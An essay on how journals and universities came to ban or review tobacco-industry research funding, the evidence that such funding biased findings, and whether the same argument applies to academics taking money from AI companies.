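# Tobacco-Funding Bans in Universities and Journals as a Precedent for Refusing AI Company Money

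## How journals and universities came to refuse tobacco money

Since 1995, a number of medical journals have refused to publish research funded by tobacco companies, and a number of universities have refused the companies' grants. Editors and faculties adopted these rules after concluding that publicly disclosing who paid for a piece of work did not protect science from the funder. Critics of AI companies now ask whether AI safety researchers, academics and think tanks should refuse money from firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for the same reason, or at least disclose it.

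Institutions have handled tobacco money in three ways. Under a ban, universities refuse the money and journals refuse to publish research it funded. Under special review, a university may accept the money only after a committee has examined the proposal and a senior official has approved it. Under disclosure alone, universities accept the money as usual, and journals consider the papers as usual but tell readers who funded them. The BMJ, a British general medical journal, moved from disclosure to a ban. The University of California debated a ban for years and settled on special review.

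### The BMJ changes its mind

In December 1995 the American Thoracic Society, a body of lung specialists, stopped accepting tobacco-funded research in its two journals. In *Publishing research supported by the tobacco industry*, the BMJ's editors, Roberts and Smith (1996), praised the society for telling its members not to take the money but called the publication ban a threat to science and to a free press. They argued that every sponsor has an agenda and that peer review cannot guarantee a study is valid, so journals should publish the work, name the funder and let doctors judge. They also warned that keeping some studies out would bias the conclusions of later reviews. By their account, the industry funded a good deal of research, giving out $19.5 million in American grants in 1994, which led to 375 papers.

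In 2000 the BMJ printed a debate on whether journals should refuse tobacco-funded research. King (2000), in *Why journals should not publish articles funded by the tobacco industry*, argued for refusal on behalf of the Cancer Research Campaign, a British charity. She cited the scale of the harm from smoking, the industry's record of distorting research, and internal company documents about concealed evidence and marketing to minors. Gavin Yamey and Richard Smith, then the BMJ's editor, answered that a ban would be a kind of publication bias. They accepted most of her facts and granted that tobacco-funded research was generally poor and mainly served a political agenda. They also granted that disclosure rules worked badly, since 70% of articles in journals with such rules mentioned no potential conflict of interest. They proposed better disclosure and more careful review.

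In 2003, the BMJ published an industry-funded paper by James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat that reported no clear link between passive smoking and death. Smith (2003), in *Comment from the editor*, responded to the protests that followed by saying that the journal had twice considered and rejected a ban, and that a ban "would be antiscience". He wrote that all papers have flaws, and that this one also had a large sample and a long follow-up. He was disturbed that so many critics had called it flawed without specifying the flaws.

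Ten years later his successors reversed the policy. In October 2013 the editors of the BMJ and three sister journals, Heart, Thorax and BMJ Open, announced that they would no longer consider studies partly or wholly funded by the tobacco industry. *Journal policy on research funded by the tobacco industry* (Godlee, Malone and colleagues, 2014), the editorial printed in Heart the following January, argues against relying on disclosure because bias and misconduct are often impossible to detect, and readers cannot allow for a bias they cannot see. The industry had also used research to produce doubt, at first about lung cancer and later about passive smoking and "light" cigarettes, and journals had unwittingly helped. The industry had not reformed. The same few multinationals still sold cigarettes, and the US judge Gladys Kessler had concluded that their misconduct was likely to continue.

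In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in a civil case that the US Department of Justice had brought against Philip Morris and other tobacco manufacturers. She found that the companies had engaged in fraud and racketeering, and an appeal court upheld her findings. People who wanted a ban on tobacco funding could now cite a court's findings in support of what campaigners had alleged.

New evidence explains only part of the BMJ's reversal. Malone (2013) wrote in *Changing Tobacco Control's policy on tobacco industry-funded research* that earlier editors had suspected the industry's misconduct but could not fully know it until millions of pages of company documents came out. Yet King was already citing such documents in 2000, and Yamey and Smith did not dispute them. The main change was that the editors of 2013 no longer believed a funding statement lets readers correct for the problem. The *PLoS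 Medicine* editors (2010) recorded in *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* that Yamey had changed sides by then.

The BMJ banned tobacco-funded research later than several other journals. The Journal of Health Psychology and the British Journal of Cancer had done so by 2000, PLoS Medicine, PLoS Biology and PLoS ONE by early 2010, and Tobacco Control, another BMJ title, in January 2013. These journals gave up little, since they received few such papers. PLoS Medicine had published none since its launch in 2004, and PLoS ONE only two. The PLoS editors also objected because research funders normally pay open-access publication costs, so publishing a tobacco company's paper would mean taking its money.

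BMJ widened its rule in 2024. Its *Tobacco industry funding policy* now covers all content, including opinion pieces, and excludes authors with personal financial ties to the industry. The policy defines the industry to include subsidiaries, affiliates, vape makers and organisations that the industry supports. If undeclared ties are discovered after publication, the journal will consider a retraction. Editors may still make exceptions, such as for an opinion article by someone who has worked for a tobacco company.

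Most leading journals do not ban tobacco-funded research. In 2024, reporters from the BMJ and The Investigative Desk, a Dutch group of investigative journalists, checked the policies of 40 leading journals and found bans at eight (Scimex, 2024, *Tobacco industry-backed research is still being published*). Six of the ten respiratory journals in the sample had bans, as did one oncology journal and one of the ten general medical journals, the BMJ. None of the cardiology journals had one.

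### The University of California chooses review

The University of California had much the same debate but reached a different conclusion. Its Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, resolved in 2005 that researchers must be free to accept or refuse support from any source. The resolution, which appears in the University of California's *Tobacco*, barred departments from refusing a grant because of its source unless the Regents, the governing board, directed them to.

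In January 2007 Regent John Moores asked the Senate for its view on a ban. His letter, which accompanies the reply from the Senate's chair (Oakley, 2007), cited Kessler's finding that Philip Morris's External Research Program was part of a continuing enterprise to defraud the public. But the ban before the Regents was narrow. It would have stopped tobacco companies from funding studies of tobacco use, its effects and the diseases it causes, and let them fund anything else.

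The Senate rejected the proposed ban in May 2007 by 43 votes to 4. At UC San Francisco, the health-sciences campus, 64% of respondents to a faculty survey favoured a ban, though the response rate was only 32%, according to UCSF Academic Senate's *Ballot on Tobacco Industry Funding Research*. On 20 September the Regents voted 14-4 for a compromise, The UCSD Guardian reported. University researchers then held 23 active grants worth $16 million, all from Philip Morris USA, according to California Healthline's *UC Regents Reject Ban on Tobacco-Funded Research*. The university's revenue from contracts and grants was about $4 billion in fiscal 2006 alone, so the dispute was mainly about principle.

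The UC Regents' *Regent Policy 2309* (2007) sets out the compromise. A researcher who wants tobacco money must first submit the proposal to a committee of at least three faculty members with relevant expertise. The committee judges whether the method is sound and the design would allow an objective result, and it publishes a report. The campus chancellor then decides and publishes the reasons. This procedure can catch a badly designed study, but it does not address Malone's complaint that tobacco companies use their links with reputable scientists to rebuild their public standing, however good the science.

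For some years the effect resembled a ban. *President's Report to the University of California Board of Regents* (Yudof, 2011) listed no new proposals or awards in the year to June 2011, and two older Philip Morris grants worth $2,883,471. In August 2013 Stanton Glantz, a cardiology professor at UC San Francisco who had long campaigned against the industry, announced in *The entire 10 campus University of California is free of tobacco industry research money* (Glantz, 2013) that both grants had run out. He credited the policy for the absence of industry money. The annual reports do not explain why there were no new proposals, so it remains unclear whether the review deterred researchers or Philip Morris lost interest.

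His announcement no longer holds. The Regents ended the annual reports in July 2014, and in April 2025 Chancellor Richard Lyons approved a project on ultrasound technology at UC Berkeley funded by Philip Morris International (*Chancellor's Determination and Rationale for Approval of Research Funded by Philip Morris International*, Lyons 2025). The money came through an industrial membership programme whose board chose the projects. Lyons wrote that it was doubtful whether the policy applied, and that Berkeley had run the review out of caution. The committee found the proposal novel and of significant scientific merit. The ban of 2007 would not have stopped this grant either, because the project is unrelated to tobacco.

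Other institutions adopted full bans. In January 2002 the faculty of the Harvard School of Public Health voted to accept no grant "or anything else of value" from any tobacco-related company. The vote changed little in practice. According to The Harvard Crimson's *HSPH Rejects Tobacco Funding*, the school's last such gift was $20,000 in 1997 from the food company Kraft, then a Philip Morris subsidiary. But the vote made the school eligible for money from the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking body that grew out of the 1998 settlement between the states and the industry. The foundation had set aside $2.5 million for public health schools that refused tobacco grants. UC San Diego faced a similar condition in 2002 and turned down the foundation's money because it held that one researcher's grant could not bind colleagues.

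In November 2001, the deans of 31 public health schools, including Harvard's, agreed to adopt policies of refusing tobacco money. Stanford rejected a ban in May 2007 by a vote of 21 to 10. By that September, The UCSD Guardian counted about 14 American institutions with bans, including Johns Hopkins and the University of Washington.

### Objections and replies

Opponents of a ban in California objected mainly on grounds of academic freedom, arguing that a scientist who may not take the money on offer is not free to do the research. Michael Karin of UC San Diego, who had $43,200 from Philip Morris to study how cigarette smoke causes disease, told The UCSD Guardian that the university gave researchers like him no funds of its own. Supporters answered that the university's statement on academic freedom did not mention financial arrangements, and that the industry had itself suppressed inquiry.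 The anti-tobacco lawyer Sharon Eubanks told the Regents that academic freedom "must coexist with academic honesty" (Daily Bruin, 2007). There is little evidence that bans have harmed research. When Moores asked for examples of good research that bans elsewhere had blocked, the Senate's working group knew of none, though it added that such cases would be hard to find without proper surveys.

Opponents also asked where the bans would end. During the American Thoracic Society's debate, the ethicist H. Tristram Engelhardt wondered whether money from unjust taxes would be unacceptable too. Regent Frederick Ruiz expected similar demands over nuclear energy, oil, stem-cell research and abortion. The usual reply is that tobacco is unique. The PLoS editors argued that food and drug companies can do research aimed at improving health, whereas a tobacco company sells a product with no possible health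 benefit. The California working group, whose members disagreed about the ban itself, wanted the claim of uniqueness supported by a comparison with other industries and a stated principle. Otherwise, it thought, one request for a ban would follow another.

After the BMJ's reversal, Smith (2013), in *Arguments against publishing tobacco funded research also apply to drug industry funded research*, asked the new editors whether they would also ban drug-company studies, since the evidence of misconduct there was probably greater. He warned that he would be looking for sophistry in their answers. The BMJ still publishes drug-company research. But in 2020 it committed to refusing research funded by fossil fuel producers, and it has since begun to extend that rule to its sister journals, as BMJ Group's *Ban medical research with links to the fossil fuel industry say experts* reports. The prediction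 that a tobacco ban would lead to others was therefore partly right. Supporters of the fossil fuel ban will not call it a slippery slope, but the BMJ's editors plainly no longer treat tobacco as a unique case.

British American Tobacco complained that the BMJ's 2013 policy judged studies by their funding. The company's chief scientific officer, Christopher Proctor, found the policy ironic at a time when scientists were committing to declare their funding openly, according to Tobacco Reporter's *BAT 'disappointed' at BMJ U-turn on tobacco-industry funded research*. The BMJ's editors had already argued that declaring funding does not expose the bias.

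The company had also spent heavily on research into less harmful products, where the objection has more force. If e-cigarettes help smokers who cannot quit, company studies may be the first to show it. Malone conceded that Tobacco Control might miss such work, but replied that the companies had no plan to give up cigarettes and offered to revisit the ban once they did. Her reply answers the claim that the industry has changed, but does not address the lost information. Even Legg, Clift and Gilmore, severe critics of the industry, acknowledge in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs and activities* (2023) that tobacco companies paid for much of the existing evidence on newer nicotine products. In practice the loss is limited, because four in five leading journals have no ban and can publish the work. Another journal took a middle course. Under *The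 New International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health (IJERPH) Policy* (2018), its editors refuse papers with tobacco money but ask only for disclosure of money from the e-cigarette industry.

### How the money gets round a ban

A ban works only if editors and administrators can tell which money comes from tobacco companies. These companies have long paid for research through front groups, which present themselves as independent while the industry funds them and benefits from their work. Legg and colleagues name the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which dates from the 1950s, and the Center for Indoor Air Research, which the industry created in the 1980s to mislead the public about passive smoking. Legal settlements closed both in the late 1990s, and a federal court later barred American tobacco companies from recreating them.

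The American litigation did not bind Philip Morris International. In September 2017 the company launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, a nominally independent scientific body, and pledged it nearly $1 billion. The pledge agreement tied the money to research on "tobacco harm reduction", which in practice favours new nicotine products over measures that cut tobacco sales. In 2020 the parties revised the agreement, changing its description of the foundation from "free from influence" to "free from improper influence".

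Legg and colleagues followed the Foundation for four years and collected over 700 items. Journal funding rules did not apply to much of its research, because the Foundation and its grantees published reports on their own websites or on preprint platforms. On one platform, where authors invite their own reviewers, the Foundation invited a grantee, who wrote a wholly positive review and declared no conflict of interest. The journal Drugs and Alcohol Today ran nine papers by Foundation staff and grantees while its editor-in-chief and the guest editor both had undeclared financial links to the Foundation. The publisher later attached a warning to all nine. Legg and colleagues could not establish whether those links affected the editorial decisions.

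Journals with bans also published research funded indirectly by tobacco companies. BMJ Open retracted a paper in 2023 after it emerged that the listed funder took sponsorship from the Foundation, which was funded by Philip Morris International. The same year, the editors of PLOS ONE admitted in *Expression of Concern* (2023) that they had published a study whose declared funder, the Smoking Research Foundation, had received tobacco industry support. In both cases the authors had named their funder, but the editors had not known about its tobacco ties.

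Institutions could act on the tobacco link when it was public. The Durango Herald reported that seventeen public health deans rejected the Foundation's money before it had issued any research grants. Philip Morris International's pledge ended in 2023, and the next year the Foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. In its *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change to Global Action to End Smoking* (2024), the World Health Organization then repeated its advice to governments not to work with the Foundation, on the ground that it still ran on the company's money.

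Acquisitions are harder to deal with, because a tobacco company can buy a researcher's existing funder. Wytse van den Bosch, a Dutch scientist, held a 2018 grant from the drug company Vectura when Philip Morris International bought it in 2021. A European Respiratory Society journal published his study anyway, ruling that the grant predated the purchase. When a tobacco company buys a funder, the BMJ's present policy normally applies the ban only to papers the journal has not yet accepted. The Cancer Research Campaign used a different test in 1999, exempting most subsidiaries that did not carry a tobacco company's name. The University of California now keeps a list of entities with tobacco links, and its research office warns campuses in *Proposals to the Tobacco Industry* that a subsidiary's connection to the industry may not be obvious.

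## How tobacco funding biased research

The best-known evidence that tobacco money sways conclusions comes from reviews of passive smoking. For *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with tobacco ties had written 29 of those. Barnes and Bero counted authors as tied to the industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored. Two assessors, who knew neither the hypotheses nor the authors' names, scored the quality of each article.

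| Authors of the review | Found it not harmful | Found it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| With tobacco ties | 29 | 2 |
| Without known ties | 10 | 65 |

Barnes and Bero expressed the difference as an odds ratio. Authors with tobacco ties found no harm in 29 articles and harm in 2, so their odds of finding no harm were 29 divided by 2, or 14.5. Other authors found no harm in 10 articles and harm in 65, which gives odds of about 0.15. Dividing the first odds by the second gives a crude odds ratio of about 94. After adjusting for article quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, Barnes and Bero put the ratio at 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. None of those factors predicted the conclusion once the authors' ties were taken into account.

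Authors with tobacco industry ties found no harm in 94% of their reviews, compared with 13% for other authors, so they were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. Reading the odds ratio of 88 as "88 times as likely" overstates the difference, because odds ratios are much larger than ratios of probabilities when an outcome is common.

The interval is wide because only two tied reviews found harm. The crude ratio would have been 195 with one such review and 61 with three. The usual formula for the uncertainty adds the reciprocals of the four counts in the table, and the count of two contributes about three-quarters of the total. The size of the association is therefore very uncertain, but even a ratio of 16, the bottom of the interval, would be a strong association.

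### The same pattern with e-cigarettes

Tobacco companies now make e-cigarettes too, and e-cigarette research shows a similar split. In the most quoted figures, 95.1% of studies without conflicts of interest found potential harm, against 7.7% of tobacco-funded ones. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) attributes these figures to a 2019 meta-analysis of 94 publications. All 94 were laboratory studies, either chemical analyses of e-cigarette liquid and vapour or in vitro experiments. Two assessors judged the blinded abstracts, and the researchers compared how often the abstracts reported potential harm. They did not pool the measurements, as a meta-analysis would. They also sorted papers by their authors' financial conflicts of interest, a wider category than funding for the study.

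The percentages imply small samples, in which 58 of 61 papers without a conflict found potential harm, compared with 13 of 33 with any industry conflict and one of 13 with a tobacco conflict. The odds ratio for finding no harm was 66.9, with an interval from 8.1 to 552.9. "Potential harm" is also easy to find, since a laboratory can detect a toxic substance in vapour at levels well below those in smoke. The figures are good evidence that authors with industry ties reported different findings, but they don't reliably show how dangerous e-cigarettes are.

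Opinion pieces matter as well. In a study summarised by UCSF (2019), researchers sorted 826 articles by their position on whether smokers should switch to e-cigarettes or smokeless tobacco to reduce harm. Of these, 49% endorsed the idea, and most of those reported no original data. Once the researchers left out the minority of articles with obvious industry funding, opponents outnumbered supporters, 49% to 41%.

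Another much-repeated figure is that JUUL Labs, an American e-cigarette company, reported or properly declared only 46% of the prespecified outcomes in its clinical trials. Watts, Rose and colleagues (2024) cite it in *New image, same tactics*. It comes from *E-cigarette manufacturers' compliance with clinical trial reporting expectations*, by DeVito, Dysdale and colleagues. In August 2020, DeVito's team looked up five JUUL trials on the American public registry, where companies list in advance what they will measure, and searched for the results. The registry itself had none. One journal article and four conference posters covered four of the trials, and the fifth had no public results. Of 61 outcomes, the company had reported or openly accounted for 28, reported eight with problems, and left out 24. One was unclear. The missing outcomes included nicotine withdrawal, smoking urges and blood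 pressure.

In an earlier study of 67 trials in top medical journals, the same team found that 57.2% of outcomes had been reported correctly. JUUL's 46% was worse, but the journal figure was also low, and posters have less room than journal articles. In the online responses to *E-cigarette manufacturers' compliance*, a JUUL vice president wrote that the company had given the full data to the US Food and Drug Administration and had since published more. DeVito and his co-authors acknowledged that two more of the five trials had appeared in journals, but replied that data sent to a regulator do not necessarily reach doctors or the public. All five trials had finished before 20 December 2018, when the tobacco company Altria bought 35% of JUUL. The 46% covers one e-cigarette company's reporting at one point in time, so it does not measure tobacco-funded science in general.

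### How money can bias a literature

None of these comparisons explains how the funding and the conclusions were linked. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several mechanisms that other industries have used, most of which require no fraud.

The simplest way to bias research is to suppress results. A company that owns the data can publish the welcome findings and withhold the rest, so the literature is misleading even though every published paper is accurate. Suppression would leave gaps like those in JUUL's reporting. But DeVito and colleagues could not tell what the missing results were or why they were missing, and inexperience with the registry could also explain the gaps.

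Researchers can also bias a study through its design, by choosing whom to compare, what to measure and how long to follow participants. Suppose a study of passive smoking counts people as unexposed because their spouses do not smoke, although many of them work among smokers. The study will understate the harm even if every calculation is correct.

Companies can distract from the harm their products do by funding research on other causes of the same health problem. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, tobacco companies promoted research on the link between asbestos and lung cancer, and Coca-Cola has funded extensive work on the link between inactivity and obesity. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong with such a study, but the funding biases how much attention the other cause receives.

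Industrial selection is the hardest mechanism to detect, because the funder can support researchers whose methods already favour its product, without influencing anyone. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) introduced the idea with a case from heart medicine. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular beats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, but cancelled Winkle's contracts when he found signs of deadly side effects. Morganroth kept his funding, published a lot and became influential, and counting irregular beats became standard even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that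 the drugs increased deaths. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth's published methods were much the same before and after the companies started paying him, so he could honestly have said that the money had not changed his mind.

Holman and Bruner then built a computer model to check whether selection alone could produce this result. In the model, 20 simulated researchers choose between two treatments, A and B. A truly succeeds 50% of the time and B 45%, but each researcher's method gives its own success rates, drawn at random around the true ones, so some methods make B look better. In every round, the researchers test whichever treatment they believe is better, share the data with their contacts and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Occasionally one leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already there. The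 chance of copying a given researcher is proportional to the number of experiments that researcher runs per round, so productive researchers pass on their methods more often.

A company that sells B now pays for extra experiments by anyone whose method shows B succeeding more than 48% of the time. The company doesn't change what these researchers believe or how they work. Even so, the community becomes less likely to settle on A, especially as the company spends more. If all the researchers use the same method, the company can't select among them by method, and the effect disappears.

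Public money can make the bias worse. When Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive researchers, it disproportionately rewarded those whom the company had already made productive. The agency helped only if it ignored company-funded experiments when judging productivity. The model shows that selection can bias a field of honest researchers, but it does not estimate how much selection has biased tobacco research.

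In a hypothetical example, 50 honest laboratories use a method that finds harm 80% of the time, and 50 equally honest ones use a method that finds it 20% of the time. If each publishes one study, 40 from the first group and 10 from the second find harm, or 50% of the total. If a company's funding then triples the second group's output, that group publishes 150 studies, 30 of which find harm. The share of all studies finding harm falls to 35% (70 of 200), though nobody has cheated or changed a method.

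The effect can continue after the funding ends. Suppose the company stops paying and a new generation of 100 laboratories copies the old ones in proportion to their output, so that 75 adopt the second method and 25 the first. If each runs one study, 35 of the 100 studies find harm, and every laboratory can truthfully declare that it has no industry funding.

### From bias to a ban

All the comparisons of authors with and without tobacco industry ties are observational, so they cannot easily separate authors whom the money influenced from authors whom the companies chose because they already agreed. Barnes and Bero adjusted for article quality, but not for what authors believed before they had ties.

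In the e-cigarette literature, the link between funding and results may partly reflect which researchers take the money. *The fallacy of science is science*, a study of conflicts of interest in vaping articles, found that tobacco ties multiplied the odds of a favourable result by about 30 and drug-company ties by about 2.9. Some drug companies sell nicotine gum and patches, which compete with e-cigarettes, so one would expect their money to make favourable results less likely. Perhaps researchers who want to help smokers quit are more likely both to work with drug companies and to welcome e-cigarettes, but this is a guess and would not explain the much larger figure for tobacco. Studies that followed the same researchers before and after their first funding would be more informative.

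A link between funding and conclusions also cannot establish which side is wrong. Other evidence did that for passive smoking, and by 1986 the US Surgeon General had concluded that passive smoking causes lung cancer in non-smokers.

Influence and selection both move the literature in the funder's favour, so the case for a ban does not depend on telling them apart. But bans address some mechanisms better than others. A university that refuses tobacco grants prevents the extra research they would have funded on its own campus, though the company may fund it elsewhere. A journal that refuses tobacco-funded papers leaves the laboratories funded and may reject sound studies. Neither kind of ban reveals suppressed results, and journal bans give companies another excuse not to publish. Trial registries and a legal duty to report results are better suited to revealing them.

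Disclosure helps readers scrutinize a paper and lets researchers compare funded work with the rest, but only if authors declare their ties. Martínez, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes*, examined 404 publications indexed up to August 2014. They found no disclosure statement in 37.1%, including nearly a quarter of the original research articles. In another 4.5%, the authors declared no conflict but acknowledged money from a drug, tobacco or e-cigarette company. Undeclared ties also distort studies of funding bias by putting industry-backed authors in the comparison group. If those authors favor the industry, the studies underestimate the bias.

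Even with complete disclosure, readers would not know how large a correction to make. In the invented example, removing exactly the 100 extra studies would bring the figure back to 50%, but readers cannot tell from a funding statement which studies would have existed without the money. Discarding everything from the funded laboratories would leave only the first group, and a figure of 80%. Disclosure also does not help with unpublished results. The BMJ's editors were right that a funding statement does not let readers undo the bias, although it does give them reason to look for it.

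### Marking and testing industry studies

Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, keeps industry-funded trials in its review of e-cigarettes. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks et al., 2025) included 104 studies. Of the 97 that reported their funding, 16 had support from the tobacco or vaping industry, either for the study or for its authors. The reviewers marked these 16 with an asterisk and repeated their pooled analyses without them to see whether the results changed. They rated none of the 16 as having a low risk of bias.

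The review's main comparison combined nine trials with 2,703 participants. People given nicotine e-cigarettes were 1.55 times as likely to quit smoking as people given nicotine replacement such as patches or gum. Only one of the nine trials had industry funding, and excluding it raised the figure to 1.60. The finding that e-cigarettes help people quit suits the industry, but it did not depend on the industry's trial. A reviewer who had left that trial out from the start would have reached the same conclusion, but could not have shown readers that including it did not change the conclusion.

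This method keeps data that a ban would exclude, and it puts a number on the possible bias, which a funding statement alone does not do. It can also reveal industry ties that a trial's funding statement doesn't show. For example, Lindson and colleagues flagged a trial funded by a US government institute because its lead author declared support from Philip Morris International and the foundation the company financed.

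Comparing the industry's trials with independent ones requires honest declarations and enough independent trials. The comparison cannot restore trials that companies never published, and it would not expose industrial selection if independent researchers had already adopted the favoured method, as they did with the heart drugs. It also suits trials better than reviews. The quitting trials all measured abstinence after at least six months, often confirmed by a chemical test. Barnes and Bero studied review articles, in which authors choose what to cite and how to weigh it, and there is no pooled result to recalculate without the industry's contribution. The case for refusing tobacco-funded work is therefore stronger for such reviews and commentary than for registered trials that report all their outcomes.

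## Does the tobacco argument apply to AI companies?

The argument for refusing AI company money has four premises:

1. Funders with a stake in the findings bias research.
2. AI companies have such a stake.
3. Disclosure and peer review do not correct the bias.
4. Refusing the money would do more good than harm.

Someone could accept the first three and still take the money, because refusing it might make matters worse. Several academics who compare technology companies with tobacco companies hold roughly that view.

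### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) lists four things that tobacco companies gained by funding universities, then looks for the same gains among 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco industry programme for recruiting scientists.

| What the funder gains | Tobacco companies | Technology companies |
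|---|---|---|
| A responsible image | Jurors in a 1990 trial saw a list of the universities that the industry's research council supported | Google, Facebook and others founded the Partnership on AI; the rights group Access Now later left, having seen no change in the companies' attitudes |
| Influence over universities and events | Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a Toronto law conference after law students helped bring charges over a cigarette sale to a minor | At least two of the companies were top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, every year from 2015 |
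| Influence over research questions | The council turned down proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking | Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" |
| Sympathetic academics | Philip Morris looked for European scientists who might testify against rules on passive smoking | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, took advice on which AI ethicists his foundation should fund |

Some of these parallels are loose. Google gave its instruction to its own employees, and sponsoring a conference does not show that the sponsor changed what anyone said there. The tobacco examples also rest on internal documents that came out through litigation. Abdalla and Abdalla had no such documents for technology companies, so they argued only that the money can distort research, whether or not the companies intend it to.

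They also admitted to choosing tobacco partly for its effect on readers. Academics who saw early versions insisted that peer review would protect them, and engaged more critically once tobacco was mentioned. But disliking cigarette companies is not evidence about AI companies, so each premise needs its own support.

Abdalla and Abdalla also counted how many computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had ties to the 14 companies as of 2020. Of the 135 who worked on AI, 83 had published enough about their funding to be classified, and 48 of those (58%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies. Adding graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, raised the figure to 75 of 85, or 88%. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites the 88% as a sign of how far industry incentives reach into universities. The 88% leaves out 50 professors whose ties were unknown.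 If none of them had any, the share would be 56%.

Of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 (58%) had direct funding, the same share as among AI professors in general. This isn't evidence that companies singled out their potential critics. But by this count, few AI professors at these four elite universities could demonstrate complete independence.

Abdalla and Abdalla wanted all researchers to post their full funding history online, universities to publish a position on company grants, and computer scientists to seek out opponents of their ideas. They did not call for a general ban on company money, which they thought more acceptable for work on technical problems. But they wanted anyone who studies how the companies' technology affects society to be financially independent of the companies, which amounts to a ban for that kind of research.

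### Do interested funders bias research?

The evidence that tobacco funding biased research is strong, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite similar patterns in research on drugs and sugary drinks. There is less evidence about technology companies, and the most detailed concerns social media.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. In 49% of them, public records showed that at least one author had worked for, collaborated with or taken funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft in the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover. Only 20% of the papers showed readers any tie, whether in a declaration, an acknowledgement or an author's affiliation.

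The researchers also found ties among the people who had judged the papers, including 34% of 80 academic editors and 30% of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named. Assuming that anonymous reviewers had ties at a similar rate, the researchers estimated that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer. That estimate is less reliable than the 49% figure, because the named reviewers had worked on only 49 of the papers. The definition of a tie is also broad enough to include having recently written a paper with a Microsoft employee, even if the study being judged is about Twitter.

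Papers with industry ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation, and unusually rare in work on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm from the platforms. One would expect this pattern if companies were steering attention from their products to their users. But the researchers could not tell whether the money had changed what people studied or had gone to people who already studied those topics (industrial selection). They also did not test whether any results were false. Their evidence concerns social media research, and AI safety research may differ.

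*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share acknowledging industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers reached a high citation rate, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than expected. This makes company money influential, but the study measured citations and did not compare conclusions. Companies may simply back researchers with more computing power and more useful projects.

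In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Kumar (2026) objects that his own field is biased against AI. He is a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and takes no money from the industry. He argues that most work in AI ethics is critical of AI, partly because journals and grant-makers reward people who find problems. On this view, a few company-funded enthusiasts make the literature more balanced.

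Kumar was responding to an open letter by two philosophers of science, who explained it in a guest post on a philosophy blog. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender (2026) urged philosophy journals to require disclosure of industry ties. Callender replied to Kumar in the comments that biased work can do damage even when it is a small minority. Public and non-profit bodies paid for most of the research that linked smoking to lung cancer, yet the tobacco industry still spread doubt. Callender is right that a critical majority is no safeguard. But neither he nor Kumar measured how far company money has changed what philosophers conclude about AI, so the size of that bias is unknown.

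### What do AI companies want from research?

A frontier AI company has a stake in research on whether its models are safe, because a bad result can delay a release, put off customers or strengthen the case for a new law. Four Meta employees have accused the company of acting on a similar stake. They gave Congress documents that they said showed Meta hiding research on the risks its apps and virtual-reality devices pose to children. Meta answered that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy, Bak-Coleman and colleagues report.

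Having a stake is different from committing fraud to protect it. No court has made a finding against a frontier AI company comparable to Judge Kessler's against the tobacco manufacturers. Guest (2026) writes in *We've been here before!* that there is much to suggest AI companies are knowingly misleading the public, but that is an accusation. The lack of a ruling proves little, since the most damaging tobacco documents came out only after years of litigation. Still, the BMJ's editors could base their ban partly on an established record of deception, and critics of AI companies cannot yet do the same.

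AI companies also publicise dangers that a tobacco company would have denied. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could disrupt the labour market more severely and for longer than earlier technologies. Huamani's *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that he suggested taxes on "relevant companies" could help pay for a basic income. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026) also warns that AI could cause instability for many workers.

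Kayser-Bril (2026) replies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that such warnings can serve the companies too. He writes for AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinises automated decision-making. He thinks the claim that AI might wipe out civilisation distracts politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and lets companies argue that only they can control what they build. He notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed one. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning about extinction, and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

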